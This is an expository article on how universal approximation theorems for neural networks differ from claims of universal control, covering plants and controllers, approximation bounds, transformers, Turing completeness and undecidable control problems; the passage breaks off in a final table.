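# Universal function approximation and universal control: what each claim says about trained neural networks

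## Networks, controllers and scores: the background

Universal function approximation is a property of some families of functions, including neural networks. A family has this property if, for every continuous target function (roughly, one without jumps) on a bounded closed region and every error tolerance, some member of the family stays within that tolerance of the target. Universal control would be the ability to solve every control problem in some class, so the term is not well defined until that class is specified. Mathematicians have proved universal approximation for many kinds of network, but universal control does not follow from those proofs.

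In engineering, the sense used here, control means choosing a system's inputs so that it behaves as wanted. For example, a thermostat controls the temperature of a room, and an autopilot controls the heading of an aircraft. Writers on AI safety also use "control" to mean human oversight of AI systems, which is a separate subject.

### Networks as families of functions

A neural network takes in numbers, does arithmetic on them using adjustable numbers called weights, and outputs other numbers. With the weights fixed, the network is one function, so the same input always gives the same output. Changing a weight gives a slightly different function, so a network with unset weights is a family of functions, one for each setting of the weights. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, treats networks this way, as "parametric function classes", starting with the straight line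 and building up to them.

The line y = wx + b has two weights, the slope w and the intercept b. Linear regression picks the w and b that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and a list of observed pairs of x and y. Ye derives a formula that gives these weights directly, provided the observations are varied enough.

The simplest true network replaces the single line with a sum of S-shaped curves. For one input x it has the form

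f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + … + aₙσ(wₙx + bₙ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a curve that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. Each term is one hidden unit of the network. Its w sets how steep the climb is, its b sets where the climb happens, and its a sets how high it goes. Take two units with w = 10 and a = 1 in both, and b = 10 in one and −10 in the other. The result is a staircase: close to 0 for x well below −1, close to 1 between −1 and 1, close to 2 beyond that. Now change the a of the unit with b = −10 from 1 to −1. The staircase becomes a plateau, about 1 in the middle and about 0 on both sides. With enough units such pieces add up to something near any continuous curve on a bounded stretch, which is roughly what the universal approximation theorem asserts.

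Training is a search through the family for weights that improve a number computed on data. In a small example, the family is y = wx, with a single weight w, and the data are two points, (1, 2) and (2, 4). At w = 1, the predictions are 1 and 2, the gaps are 1 and 2, and the mean squared error is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The error changes with w at a rate of −5 there, so raising w lowers the error. Raising w by a tenth of the size of that rate, to 1.5, reduces the error to 0.625. Recomputing the rate and repeating the step brings w to 1.75 and the error to about 0.16. This procedure is called gradient descent, and large networks are trained with more elaborate versions of it that adjust millions or billions of weights at once.

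For the straight line, this search cannot get stuck on a poor fit, because the error has no low point except the lowest. But Ye describes training a network as a large-scale non-convex optimisation problem, which means the error can have other low points. A search that only steps downhill can settle in one of these while much better weights exist elsewhere in the family.

An evaluation metric is any number people use to score a network, such as a loss or reward during training, or a success rate or benchmark result afterwards. Training reflects what the designers wanted only through such a number.

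### Plants, controllers and the loop between them

*Control Applications of Neural Nets*, a set of teaching notes, defines the plant as "the thing being controlled" and the controller as "the thing doing the controlling". Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, teach control theory with the example of keeping a stick upright on the palm of the hand. In this example, the plant is the stick and the arm that carries it. The controller is the brain, which receives the stick's position through the eyes and responds with a force at the hand.

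Engineers usually set up the example as a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it. *Learning Feedforward and Recurrent Deterministic Spiking Neuron Network Feedback Controllers* (2017) gives the standard formulation. The control signals are forces that push the cart. The measured quantities are the pole's angle from upright and its angular velocity, and the set point, the value to hold, is zero for both. A controller for this plant is a function that takes these two numbers and returns a force. Some controllers also remember past measurements, which gives the function more inputs. A neural network can be such a function, which connects approximation theory to control theory.

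In principle, a controller could balance the pole without observing it, by playing back an exact sequence of pushes worked out in advance. The teaching notes describe this open-loop control as making the controller the inverse of the plant, so that the response equals the desired response, but add that we may not know the plant well enough to invert it. A closed loop, as IEEE's *Closed Loop Systems* defines it, measures the output, compares it with the reference and uses the difference to make corrections. A draught or a slightly wrong estimate of the pole's weight then matters much less, because its effect shows up in the next measurement.

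In the closed loop, each push changes the angle that the controller receives next, so the controller's inputs depend on its earlier outputs. In ordinary curve fitting, the inputs don't depend on the predictions, so a poor prediction at one point doesn't change the next input.

To stabilise a plant is to bring it to a target state and keep it there, or near it, despite small disturbances. Leong and Doyle remark that a stick hanging down from the hand is trivial to stabilise, since gravity pulls it back towards vertical. When the stick is upright, gravity makes every lean worse. In their model, an uncorrected lean grows at the exponential rate √((M + m)g/(Ml)), where M is the mass of the arm, m is the mass of the stick, l is the effective length of the stick and g is the acceleration of gravity. With one set of their example values (3.25 kg, 0.1 kg and 1 m), the lean doubles about every 0.22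 seconds. With a stick a quarter as long, it doubles about every 0.11 seconds. Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical delay between seeing and acting. Before the hand responds, the long stick's lean has therefore grown by a factor of about 2.5, and the short stick's by a factor of between six and seven. This is why, as they observe, a short stick is harder to balance than a long one, which anyone can check with an extendable pointer.

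Engineers sort control problems by what they want the plant to do. Sutton, Barto and Williams, in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, divide them into regulation and tracking, where the plant has to follow a reference, and optimal control, where the aim is to maximize or minimize a number computed from the plant's behaviour. Balancing the pole is a regulation problem if the goal is to hold the angle at zero, and an optimal control problem if the goal is to keep the pole up for as many steps as possible.

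Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a controller by rewarding it, takes the optimal-control view but uses different names for nearly everything. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on the subject, notes that its agent, environment and action are what engineers call the controller, plant and control signal. The controller's rule is called a policy, and it gives the probability of each possible action in each state. The chapter also covers pole-balancing, where failure means that the pole passes a given angle or the cart runs off the track. It scores the task in two ways. One gives a reward of +1 for every step without a failure, so the total is the number of steps before failure. The other gives −1 at each failure and 0 at all other times, and counts later failures less than earlier ones.

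Both scores are highest when the pole stays up as long as possible. A policy that lets the pole rock back and forth just inside the permitted angle therefore earns as much reward as one that holds it still, but an engineer who wanted the pole upright and at rest would accept only the second. According to the chapter, rewards must truly indicate what the designer wants done. Choosing such rewards takes some thought even for a pole on a cart.

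Scoring the plant's behaviour is more practical than scoring the controller's output. In curve fitting, each training input comes with the right answer. *Neural Networks in Control Systems* points out that when a network trains as a controller, the right answer (the input that the plant ought to receive) is not readily available. Nobody has a list of the correct force for each angle and speed of the pole, but one can observe whether the pole stayed up.

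### Three questions behind one word

A person who calls neural networks universal may have any of these in mind:

1. Does the family contain a function that would do the job?
2. Does training find such a function, from a feasible amount of data and computation?
3. Does the function that training found do the job once it acts on a plant?

Deep learning theorists already distinguish whether a good function exists from how to find it. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) is organised around approximation theory, optimisation theory and statistical learning theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise separates the questions of which target functions a network can represent efficiently, when and why training reaches useful solutions, and why large models perform well on data beyond their training sample. Ye's opening chapter has separate entries for representing an unknown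 function, finding the parameters in practice and the size of the dataset. Optimisation and sample size are both part of learnability, which concerns whether a given training procedure reaches a good function with a feasible amount of computation and data.

The question about the plant does not reduce to any of these, at least in their usual form. Performance beyond the training sample normally means performance on new inputs from the same source as the training inputs. In a closed loop, the controller helps produce its own inputs, so changing the controller changes their source. Suppose a network trains on recordings of an expert balancing a pole and learns to match the expert's forces very closely on average. The recordings contain few large leans because the expert seldom let one develop. If a small error by the network produces a large lean, the close match on the recordings is poor evidence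 of what the network will do there.

The existence of a good function in the family leaves the other two questions open, because training may never reach it, or may reach a function that scores well on its data but drops the pole. Universal approximation guarantees a network close to any given continuous function, but it does not guarantee that a working controller exists, and for some plants none does.

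It is easy to find texts that treat approximation and control as one question. The *Control Systems* chapter of the manual for the Neural Network Toolbox (2005), an engineering software package, explains that universal approximation makes layered networks "a popular choice for modeling nonlinear systems and for implementing general-purpose nonlinear controllers". (A nonlinear system is one whose response is not simply proportional to its inputs.) The remark about popularity is unobjectionable, and the theorem is the relevant kind of result for modelling a plant, since a model is an approximation. "General-purpose controller" is a much stronger description, because it concerns what happens when the network runs in the loop with many different plants, which the approximation theorem does not address.

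### A plant with one number

A plant small enough to follow by hand makes these distinctions easier to test. Its state is a single number x. At each step x doubles and the controller adds an input u, which must lie between −1 and 1:

next x = 2x + u

The target is x = 0. The doubling is like gravity on the upright stick, since it makes any distance from the target grow unless the controller acts. The limit on u is like the hand's limited strength, so there are starting points from which no controller can recover.

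The reference controller sets the input u to −2x, which would cancel the doubling exactly, but clips it to the range from −1 to 1. Here is one run, starting from 0.95.

| Step | State x | −2x | Input u after the cut-off | Next state 2x + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −1.9 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −1.6 | −1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −1.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

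For four steps the controller applies the largest negative input allowed, and x falls slowly at first and then faster. When x reaches 0.2, the input needed to cancel the doubling is −0.4, which is well within the limit, so the next state is exactly 0. The rule then gives an input of 0, and x stays at 0.

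## What the universal approximation theorem says

The rule for the one-number plant (u = −2x, clipped to the range from −1 to 1) is a continuous function of x, and x stays on a bounded interval, so universal approximation applies to it. For some networks the fit is even exact. A ramp unit, usually called a ReLU, outputs 0 when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Writing r(z) for this unit, the formula

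u = 1 − 2r(x + 0.5) + 2r(x − 0.5)

gives 1 when x is below −0.5, −2x in the middle, and −1 when x is above 0.5. Two ramp units and a constant are therefore enough.

A finite network of the S-shaped units σ can approximate the rule but can't match it exactly, because a sum of smooth curves is smooth and the clipped rule has corners at −0.5 and 0.5. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, makes the same point about continuous functions in general.

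### The theorem and the order of its parts

In its usual form the theorem reads as follows.

For every continuous function f on a closed, bounded region K and every tolerance ε > 0, there exist a number of units N and weights such that the network G satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x in K.

The final condition limits the uniform error, which is the largest gap between the two functions anywhere on the region. The theorem fixes the target, the region and the tolerance before it supplies a network, so a wigglier target or a tighter tolerance may need a different network with more units.

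The statement would be false if one network size N had to work for every target. For example, if each unit's output is a step from 0 to 1, a sum of N units changes value at most N times as x increases, so it cannot stay within 0.1 of a target that swings between 0 and 1 more than N times. According to the mathematical blog post *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, no fixed width is enough for networks with one hidden layer, even if we can choose a new activation function (the curve each unit applies) for each target.

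Networks with two hidden layers are an unusual exception, because their width can stay fixed. The post constructs an activation function that follows one polynomial between 0 and 1, another between 1 and 2, and so on through an endless list that contains a close match for every continuous function. Choosing a bias selects a polynomial from the list, so the information about the function being approximated is stored in the biases, which may have to be enormous.

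Three proofs for ordinary units appeared in 1989. Funahashi's covers units whose activation function is continuous, bounded and never decreasing. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, allows any continuous activation function that tends to 0 on one side and 1 on the other, even if it decreases in places. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, require the function never to decrease but allow it to be discontinuous.

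Cybenko argues by contradiction. Suppose that networks could not get close to every continuous function on the cube. Standard theorems of analysis then imply that there is a weighting of the points of the cube, positive in some places and negative in others, under which every network's outputs sum to zero. A very steep S-curve is almost 1 on one side of a plane and almost 0 on the other, so the weighting must total zero on every piece of the cube that a plane cuts off. Only a weighting that is zero everywhere does this, which contradicts its being positive in some places and negative in others.

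An argument of this form proves that a network exists without giving its weights or size. Hornik (1991) extended the result to every continuous, bounded and nonconstant activation function. He writes in the abstract that the mappings "can be learned", although the theorem only shows that networks can approximate them.

### Building the network by hand

For a network with one input, one can write the weights down. *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025), a set of course notes, gives the shortest version. The target g is a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope stays between −1 and 1, and the tolerance is 0.1. The network has a step unit at each of the ten points 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. Each unit outputs 0 to the left of its point and 1 from there on. The first unit's output weight is g(0), and each later unit's output weight is the change in g since the previous point.

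At any x, the units to its left are on, and their weights add up to the value of g at the last point passed. Since x is less than 0.1 beyond that point and the slope is at most 1, the sum is within 0.1 of g(x). For g(x) = x²/2 and x = 0.37, four units are on and the network outputs 0.3²/2 = 0.045, while the true value is about 0.068. The largest error, just below x = 1, is 0.095. For slope M and tolerance ε, the same method uses M/ε units, rounded up. Sutherland adds that flat stretches of the target need no new steps, so the network can often use fewer units.

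Very steep S-curves can replace the steps. For example, the unit σ(1000x − 300) is practically a step at x = 0.3. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, in the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, pairs such units to form narrow plateaus, sets the height of each plateau separately, and describes the result as a lookup table for the function.

Ramp units can join the ten points with straight lines instead of a staircase. For x²/2, this cuts the largest gap from about 0.1 to 0.00125. For a jagged target with the same limit on its slope, the largest gap may only halve.

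### Almost any unit works, and so do other families

*Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) proves that networks with one hidden layer are universal if and only if their activation function is not a polynomial. The theorem applies to activation functions that are bounded on every bounded interval and continuous apart from scattered jumps. These include the ramp unit, which Hornik's condition excludes because a ramp grows without limit.

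Polynomials fail because adding more units does not raise the degree. If every unit squares its input, for example, each one computes (wx + b)², and their sum is still a quadratic, which turns only once and so cannot follow a target with several waves. Leshno and colleagues also show that the thresholds (the b's) matter. Without them, units of the form sin(wx) all output 0 at x = 0, so no sum of them can approximate cos x, which equals 1 at that point.

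The positive half of the proof is instructive. Suppose the activation function is smooth, like σ. Choose a number θ at which σ curves, and a small h. Then

[σ(θ + hx) − 2σ(θ) + σ(θ − hx)] / (h²σ″(θ)) ≈ x²

where σ″ is the second derivative. The left-hand side is a network with two hidden units and a constant. With θ = 1 and h = 0.1 it gives 0.999 at x = 1. Similar combinations produce x³, x⁴ and every higher power, and therefore every polynomial. Weierstrass proved in the nineteenth century that polynomials come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded interval, so networks do too. The output weights in this small example are about −1,100, 2,200 and −1,100, and they produce numbers no larger than 1 by almost cancelling. Such a network is a long way from anything an engineer would build.

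In this proof, networks are universal because polynomials are. Many other families of functions are also universal. Cybenko lists sums of sines and cosines, and sums of exponentials. Sutherland remarks that the claim that networks can do anything is just as true of decision trees, which reach an answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions about the input, though people seldom say so. *Surprising Properties* calls universal approximation "a rather boring result" that any sufficiently nice class of functions achieves.

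If neural networks do better than polynomials on some task, universal approximation cannot be the reason, because polynomials have the same capability. This undercuts the most common use of the theorem, which is to explain why networks succeed. Hornik and colleagues, for example, concluded that those successes were "not just flukes" but reflected the networks' general capability for universal approximation. The theorem does show that networks are not confined to some narrow class of functions, as the earliest single-layer networks were.

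### How many units

Hornik and colleagues state that their results do not address the number of units needed. Cybenko suspected that the great majority of approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

In the staircase construction, the network needs a height for each cell of a grid over the inputs. With two inputs and a grid spacing of 0.1, there are 10 × 10 = 100 cells. With ten inputs, there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, even if the target changes by no more than 0.1 within a cell.

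A cleverer construction could improve on the grid, but its size would still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Divide the ten-input cube into 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) cells of side 0.2, and put a small bump of height 0.1 in the middle of each, pointing either up or down. The resulting targets are as well behaved as the earlier ones. A network within 0.1 of one of them must be positive at the middle of every upward bump and negative at the middle of every downward one, so its weights must encode about 9.8 million independent binary choices. Each further input multiplies that number by five. Sutherland makes the general point, without this calculation, that exponential growth is necessary for arbitrary continuous targets and that no better proof will remove it.

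The way out is to stop asking for arbitrary targets. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, restricts them by how strongly they oscillate. Fourier analysis writes a function as a combination of waves. If f̂(ω) is the amount of the wave with frequency ω in the target f, Barron's constant is

C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

which adds up the amounts of all the waves, each multiplied by its frequency. A single wave cos(ωx) has C = |ω|, so faster waves cost more. When C is finite, some network with n units has a mean squared error of at most

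(2rC)²/n

on a ball of radius r, whatever the distribution of the inputs over the ball. The number of inputs does not appear in the exponent of n.

With d inputs, the unit cube fits in a ball of radius √d/2, so the bound becomes dC²/n. For ten inputs and C = 1, a mean squared error of 0.01 therefore takes at most 1,000 units, with about 12,000 weights. A smooth bell-shaped target, exp(−|x|²/2), has a C of at most √d, so the same accuracy takes at most 10,000 units, which is still far below ten billion.

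The comparison is not quite like for like, though, because Barron's bound is on mean squared error. A network that is off by 1 on one input in a hundred and exact on the rest has a mean squared error of only 0.01. (Barron cites later refinements for uniform error.) The condition on the target is also stricter than a limit on slope. If C is at most 1, then the slope is at most 1, but many functions with modest slopes have a large or infinite C. The bound can also still depend on the number of inputs, d, through C, which Barron notes is often exponentially large in d. He finds that C grows only moderately for many functions built from simpler ones by scaling, adding and composing. He suggests that functions in science and engineering often arise this way, which is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it.

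Barron's second result does separate networks from polynomials. It applies to methods that fix n functions in advance, such as the first n powers or waves, and adjust only their coefficients. For targets in Barron's class, the worst-case squared error of these methods shrinks no faster than n to the power −2/d. With ten inputs (d = 10), reducing the error tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many terms, whereas Barron's bound for networks shrinks tenfold with ten times as many units. Networks have this advantage because each unit can be moved and tilted to suit the target. It isn't unique to them, since sines with adjustable frequencies have it too.

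### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee does not extend from a bounded region to the whole line. If the target is f(x) = x, a network of S-shaped units can never output more than the sum of the absolute values of its output weights (plus any constant term), so its error exceeds any tolerance once x is large enough. Ramp units can match this target exactly, but every ramp network becomes a straight line past its last corner, so it cannot follow sin x over the whole line.

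The theorem does not restrict the network's output outside the chosen region. Suppose a network stays within 0.1 of its target between 0 and 1, and we add one more unit, 1000σ(100(x − 2)). The new unit contributes less than 10⁻⁴⁰ between 0 and 1, so the network still satisfies the theorem, but it adds 1,000 to the output at x = 3. The theorem also guarantees a network for any larger bounded region, though that network may need to be much bigger. Hornik and colleagues wrote that any failure in applications must come from poor learning, too few units, or a target that the inputs do not determine. A network can also fail because an input lies outside the region, which can happen to a controller whenever the plant drifts into a new state.

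The target must also be continuous. A thermostat rule that switches the heating fully on (1) below 20 degrees and fully off (0) above is discontinuous. A continuous network that goes from 1 to 0 must pass through ½ somewhere, where its error is ½, so a uniform error below ½ is impossible. Its average error can still be very small, because it can make the change within a hundredth of a degree. More generally, Cybenko proves that for any rule that sorts inputs into finitely many classes, some network is close to the rule everywhere except on a set as small as one likes, though the theorem does not guarantee where that set lies. Whether this approximation is good enough for control depends on what happens to the controlled system in that set, and some control problems can only be solved by a discontinuous rule.

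Matching a function over a region is much harder than passing through a finite list of points. Hornik and colleagues show that a network with n step units can reproduce any n values at n distinct inputs exactly. Hutter's slide tutorial, *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, gives a smaller count for classification. MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. By Hutter's formula, 360 hidden units are enough to label every image correctly, once a tiny random change to the images has removed exact coincidences among them. The formula holds for any labels, including random ones. A perfect fit to a list of examples is therefore weak evidence that the network approximates a sensible function between them.

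### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, take in a sequence of vectors and return another. *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of the theorem for them. If a transformer has no information about position, shuffling its inputs shuffles its outputs in the same way, so it can approximate only target functions that share this symmetry. Adding a code for each position extends the result to every continuous target function on a bounded closed region. The sequence length is fixed in advance, and the error is averaged over inputs. The layers can stay narrow, but their number grows as the allowed error shrinks.

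*Transformers are Universal In-context Learners* (Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, 2025) removes the requirement that inputs have a fixed length. The target function depends on a token and on the collection of tokens around it. For a given tolerance, a single transformer can approximate that function for any number of tokens. The result still requires the tokens to come from a bounded region and the function to vary continuously.

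These results rule out some concerns about what the architecture can represent, but they don't show that any particular achievement is likely. Sutherland's example is the function that gives the next bit of a very smart person's reply to a text of up to 128,000 bytes. Some neural network approximates this function, and so does some extremely large decision tree.

### Turing completeness and universal consistency

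Computer scientists also call a system universal if it is Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer program can, given enough time and memory. *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1995) proves this for recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs. It shows that a fixed, finite network with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The network stores the machine's unlimited memory in the digits of its units' values, so the proof needs numbers of unlimited precision. *Attention is Turing-Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) proves a similar result for transformers that generate their output step by step, again with unlimited precision.

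Universal approximation is easy to confuse with Turing completeness, but neither implies the other. Polynomials are universal approximators, yet evaluating a given polynomial takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so the polynomial cannot run a program that loops for as long as its input requires. The approximation theorem allows a different network for each target and tolerance, and each network takes inputs of a fixed size and may be slightly wrong, whereas a single Turing-complete machine handles inputs of any length and gives exact answers. Such a machine still cannot solve every problem, since Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

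Sutherland summarises a result about Boolean functions, which map a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. A network with two layers of threshold units can represent every such function, but for some functions its width must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. However, if a program can compute a function in at most T steps, a network whose size grows only as T² can represent it. Functions that can be computed quickly therefore have compact representations, which is more informative than universality alone.

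Statisticians use "universal" in a third sense. A learning procedure is universally consistent if, for any source of data, its error approaches the lowest possible for that source as the number of examples grows. Stone proved in 1977 that some very simple procedures have this property, including one that predicts the average outcome among the k most similar past examples, where k grows with the number of examples but more slowly.

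Universal approximation is a property of a family of functions, while consistency is a property of the procedure that chooses one of them. A family that can approximate any function can also fit noise, as the random labels on MNIST illustrate. Sutherland formally concludes that in yes-or-no classification with a universal family, no single number of examples is enough for every source. The usual remedy is to start with small networks and allow more units as data accumulate. Hornik and colleagues cite work by White that establishes consistency for networks in this way.

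Barron's bounds give an idea of the pace. With N examples, d inputs and n units, the mean squared error is at most a constant times

C²/n + (nd/N) log N

The first term is the approximation error, which falls as units are added. The second is the estimation error, which rises because more weights must be estimated from the same data. For a million examples, ten inputs and C = 1, the two terms balance at about 85 units, where each is about 0.012. Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* shows that a similar bound holds when the data determine the number of units, which matters in practice because C is usually unknown. These results assume that the weights are the ones that best fit the examples, and in 1993 Barron did not know of any algorithm that provably gives accurate estimates for his class of targets in a reasonable time.

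## Why no controller solves every control problem

The approximation theorems, and Barron's bounds on learning from examples, all start from a target function. A control problem starts from a plant and a goal, and there may be no function that achieves the goal. To state a control problem fully takes four things:

- the plant, meaning how its state changes and which states it may start in
- the observations that the controller receives
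- the inputs that the controller may apply
- the goal.

In the one-number example (next x = 2x + u, with u between −1 and 1), the controller observes x exactly and must bring it to 0 and keep it there. A controller solves the problem if it achieves the goal from every permitted starting state. Changing any of the four parts gives a different problem and can make a solvable problem unsolvable.

### Three readings of universal control

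Someone who claims that neural networks are universal controllers could mean any of the following:

1. For every control problem, some network solves it.
2. One controller solves every control problem.
3. One training procedure, given any control problem, returns a controller that solves it.

The claim that a single controller solves every problem is the strongest of the three. If such a controller existed, a training procedure could return it for every problem. If a training procedure always returned a working network, then every problem would have a network that solves it. A single unsolvable problem therefore refutes all three claims. Two problems that need different controllers refute only the claim about a single controller.

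The claim that one controller can solve every control problem also fails because the right action depends on the goal. At 22 degrees, a thermostat should turn the heating on if it has to hold the room at 25, but not if it has to hold it at 20. A fair version of the claim lets the controller receive the goal as an extra input, and the examples below allow this.

### Goals out of reach

Suppose the one-number plant starts at 1.1. The strongest push towards the target is u = −1, so the next state is at least 2 × 1.1 − 1 = 1.2. After that, x is at least 1.4, then 1.8, then 2.6. The excess over 1 at least doubles at every step, however hard the controller pushes. From exactly 1, a full push holds x at 1 but never brings it lower.

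If x starts between 0 and 1, a controller can bring it to the target. Each full push doubles the gap between x and 1, until x is 0.5 or less and a single input can take it the rest of the way. Even a start at 0.999 takes only ten steps. The same holds on the negative side, so the recoverable set, the states from which some controller can reach the target, is everything strictly between −1 and 1.

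The argument uses only the limit on u, so it applies to any network, a lookup table or a person at the controls, with any amount of memory and computing power. Recovering from more states requires changing the plant or the input limit. If the plant multiplies x by a at each step (with a above 1) and the input can be at most U in magnitude, the recoverable set runs from −U/(a − 1) to U/(a − 1), excluding the endpoints. Doubling U doubles the width of this set, and raising a from 2 to 3 halves it.

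In *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control*, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) distinguish two questions: whether some sequence of inputs drives a given starting state to the origin, and whether this is possible from every state, which is called null-controllability. The one-number plant can be driven to the origin from 0.95, but not from every point on the line.

All three claims are therefore false as stated. The natural fix is to restrict them to problems that at least one controller solves. Even then, the claim that each problem has a network that solves it is not guaranteed, because some solvable problems have no continuous solution.

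### Situations that look alike

Now suppose the controller measures x's distance from 0 but not its sign, so 0.9 and −0.9 both produce the reading 0.9. The next state is recoverable from 0.9 only if u is below −0.8, and from −0.9 only if u is above 0.8. No input satisfies both conditions. Memory doesn't help, because the controller has to act on its first reading. Tossing a coin to choose between an input below −0.8 and one above 0.8 would keep the next state recoverable half the time from either starting point.

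A controller that sees x can recover from either state, but no single controller can recover from both without seeing the sign. This again refutes all three claims.

When the first reading is below 0.5, the controller can apply a test input and work out the sign of x from the next reading. Suppose the first reading is 0.3 and the controller applies u = 0.2. The state becomes 0.8 if x was positive and −0.4 if it was negative, so the next reading is 0.8 or 0.4. A controller that remembers its input can then work out the sign and steer x to 0. When the first reading is 0.5 or more, any input that keeps x recoverable for one sign makes it unrecoverable for the other.

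Researchers usually model missing information with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a model in which an agent receives only noisy observations of its environment's hidden state. The agent maintains a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation. In this setting, solving a problem usually means succeeding with a high enough probability, since certainty may be impossible.

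### Choices that cannot be undone

A hypothetical room has two doors. One leads to the goal and the other to a trap with no way out. The trap is behind the left door in one world and behind the right door in another. The doors look the same in both worlds.

Opening the right door solves the first world, and opening the left door solves the second. But an agent receives the same observations in both worlds until it opens a door, so it opens the left door first with the same probability p in each. It therefore succeeds with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so its chance of success is at most ½ in at least one of the worlds.

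The agent may learn in any way, but learning cannot help because the first informative observation comes after the choice. Each of the two worlds has a network that solves it, so the example is consistent with the claim that every problem has its own network, but it refutes the claim that a single controller solves them all.

Whether this result applies to a training procedure depends on how the procedure is given the problem. If it receives a written description of the world, it can find the right door from it. If it can restart after falling into the trap, as in a simulator, it needs at most two attempts. Many physical plants don't allow restarts, and a procedure that has to learn during a single attempt in the world itself is another agent in that world, so it fails as the others do.

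An irreversible choice is much less risky if the agent can first gather information safely. Fijalkow and colleagues discuss the Tiger problem, a standard test case in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agent can listen before opening either. If each sound points to the correct door 80 per cent of the time, then after three more sounds from the left than from the right, the odds are 4³, or 64 to 1, that the tiger is on the left, and more listening can raise them further.

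The pair of worlds is a small case of what Fijalkow and colleagues call a multiple-environment model, in which the agent sees the state but does not know which of several environments it is in. They cite an observation by Raskin and Sankur that the environment becomes known as soon as the agent makes a transition that exists in only one environment. In the two-door example, the only such transitions are through the doors.

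Ordinary plants can have the same structure. Suppose the motor of the one-number plant may be wired backwards, so that the next state is either 2x + u or 2x − u. At x = 0.9, the first push must be almost full strength, and if it goes the wrong way, the controller cannot recover the plant. At x = 0.3, the controller can safely make a small trial push to test the wiring.

### Problems that no algorithm can settle

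Even when control problems come with complete descriptions, so that nothing needs to be learned, there are some classes of problem for which no program can take any description and either return a controller or report that none exists. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no algorithm always stops with the right answer. The halting problem is the standard example.

In the simplest undecidable case, the controller observes nothing. The plant has finitely many states and moves between them at random, with known probabilities that depend on the input. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of inputs leaves the plant in a target state with a probability above a given threshold. This is called the emptiness problem for probabilistic finite automata. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2025) shows that the problem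 is undecidable even for one fixed plant with seven states and a threshold of 1/7, where only the probabilities of the starting states vary.

The proof uses Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of words, the problem is to decide whether there is a sequence of pairs from the list, with repeats allowed, whose first words joined together spell the same string as their second words joined together. For example, taking (a, ab) and then (bb, b) gives "abb" both times. The problem is undecidable even for lists of five pairs.

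Rote encodes each of the two strings as the digits of a number between 0 and 1. Each input to the plant adds one pair of words to the strings. The probability of reaching the target depends on a tiny positive amount minus the squared gap between the two numbers. That amount is smaller than the squared gap for any two different strings, so the probability exceeds the threshold only if the strings are identical. A program that could settle the control problem could therefore also settle the puzzle.

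*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) applies this kind of result to planning by agents that have only probabilistic information about the state and no fixed limit on the number of steps. For such agents, it is undecidable whether a plan exists with a success probability above a given threshold. It is also undecidable whether a policy exists with an average reward above a threshold, or with a total reward above one, with or without discounting (counting later rewards less).

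The difficulty remains even when the probabilities being compared are far apart. Madani and colleagues extend their result to approximation when rewards are undiscounted. Fijalkow and colleagues show that no algorithm can tell, for every POMDP, whether the best achievable probability of eventually reaching a target is above 2/3 or below 1/3.

A control problem can be undecidable even without randomness or hidden states. Blondel and Tsitsiklis consider plants that follow one linear rule on one side of a boundary and a different linear rule on the other, with no noise, no limit on the inputs and a fully known state. With 22 state variables, it is undecidable whether some sequence of inputs drives a given state to the origin. They explain why such simple plants can be difficult using Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent networks, which can carry out any computation. A plant that is a network of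 this kind can be designed to reach the origin exactly when a program stops. For one such plant, with about 1,000 state variables and no inputs, no algorithm can tell from the starting state whether it will ever reach the origin.

Small changes to a problem can restore computability, so it matters exactly which problem each result covers.

| Control problem | What algorithms can do | Source |
|---|---|---|
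| Finitely many states, fully observed: the best probability of reaching a target | Compute it in polynomial time | Fijalkow and colleagues |
| Partly observed, fixed number of steps: whether a policy earns a given total reward | Decide it, but probably not in polynomial time | Fijalkow and colleagues |
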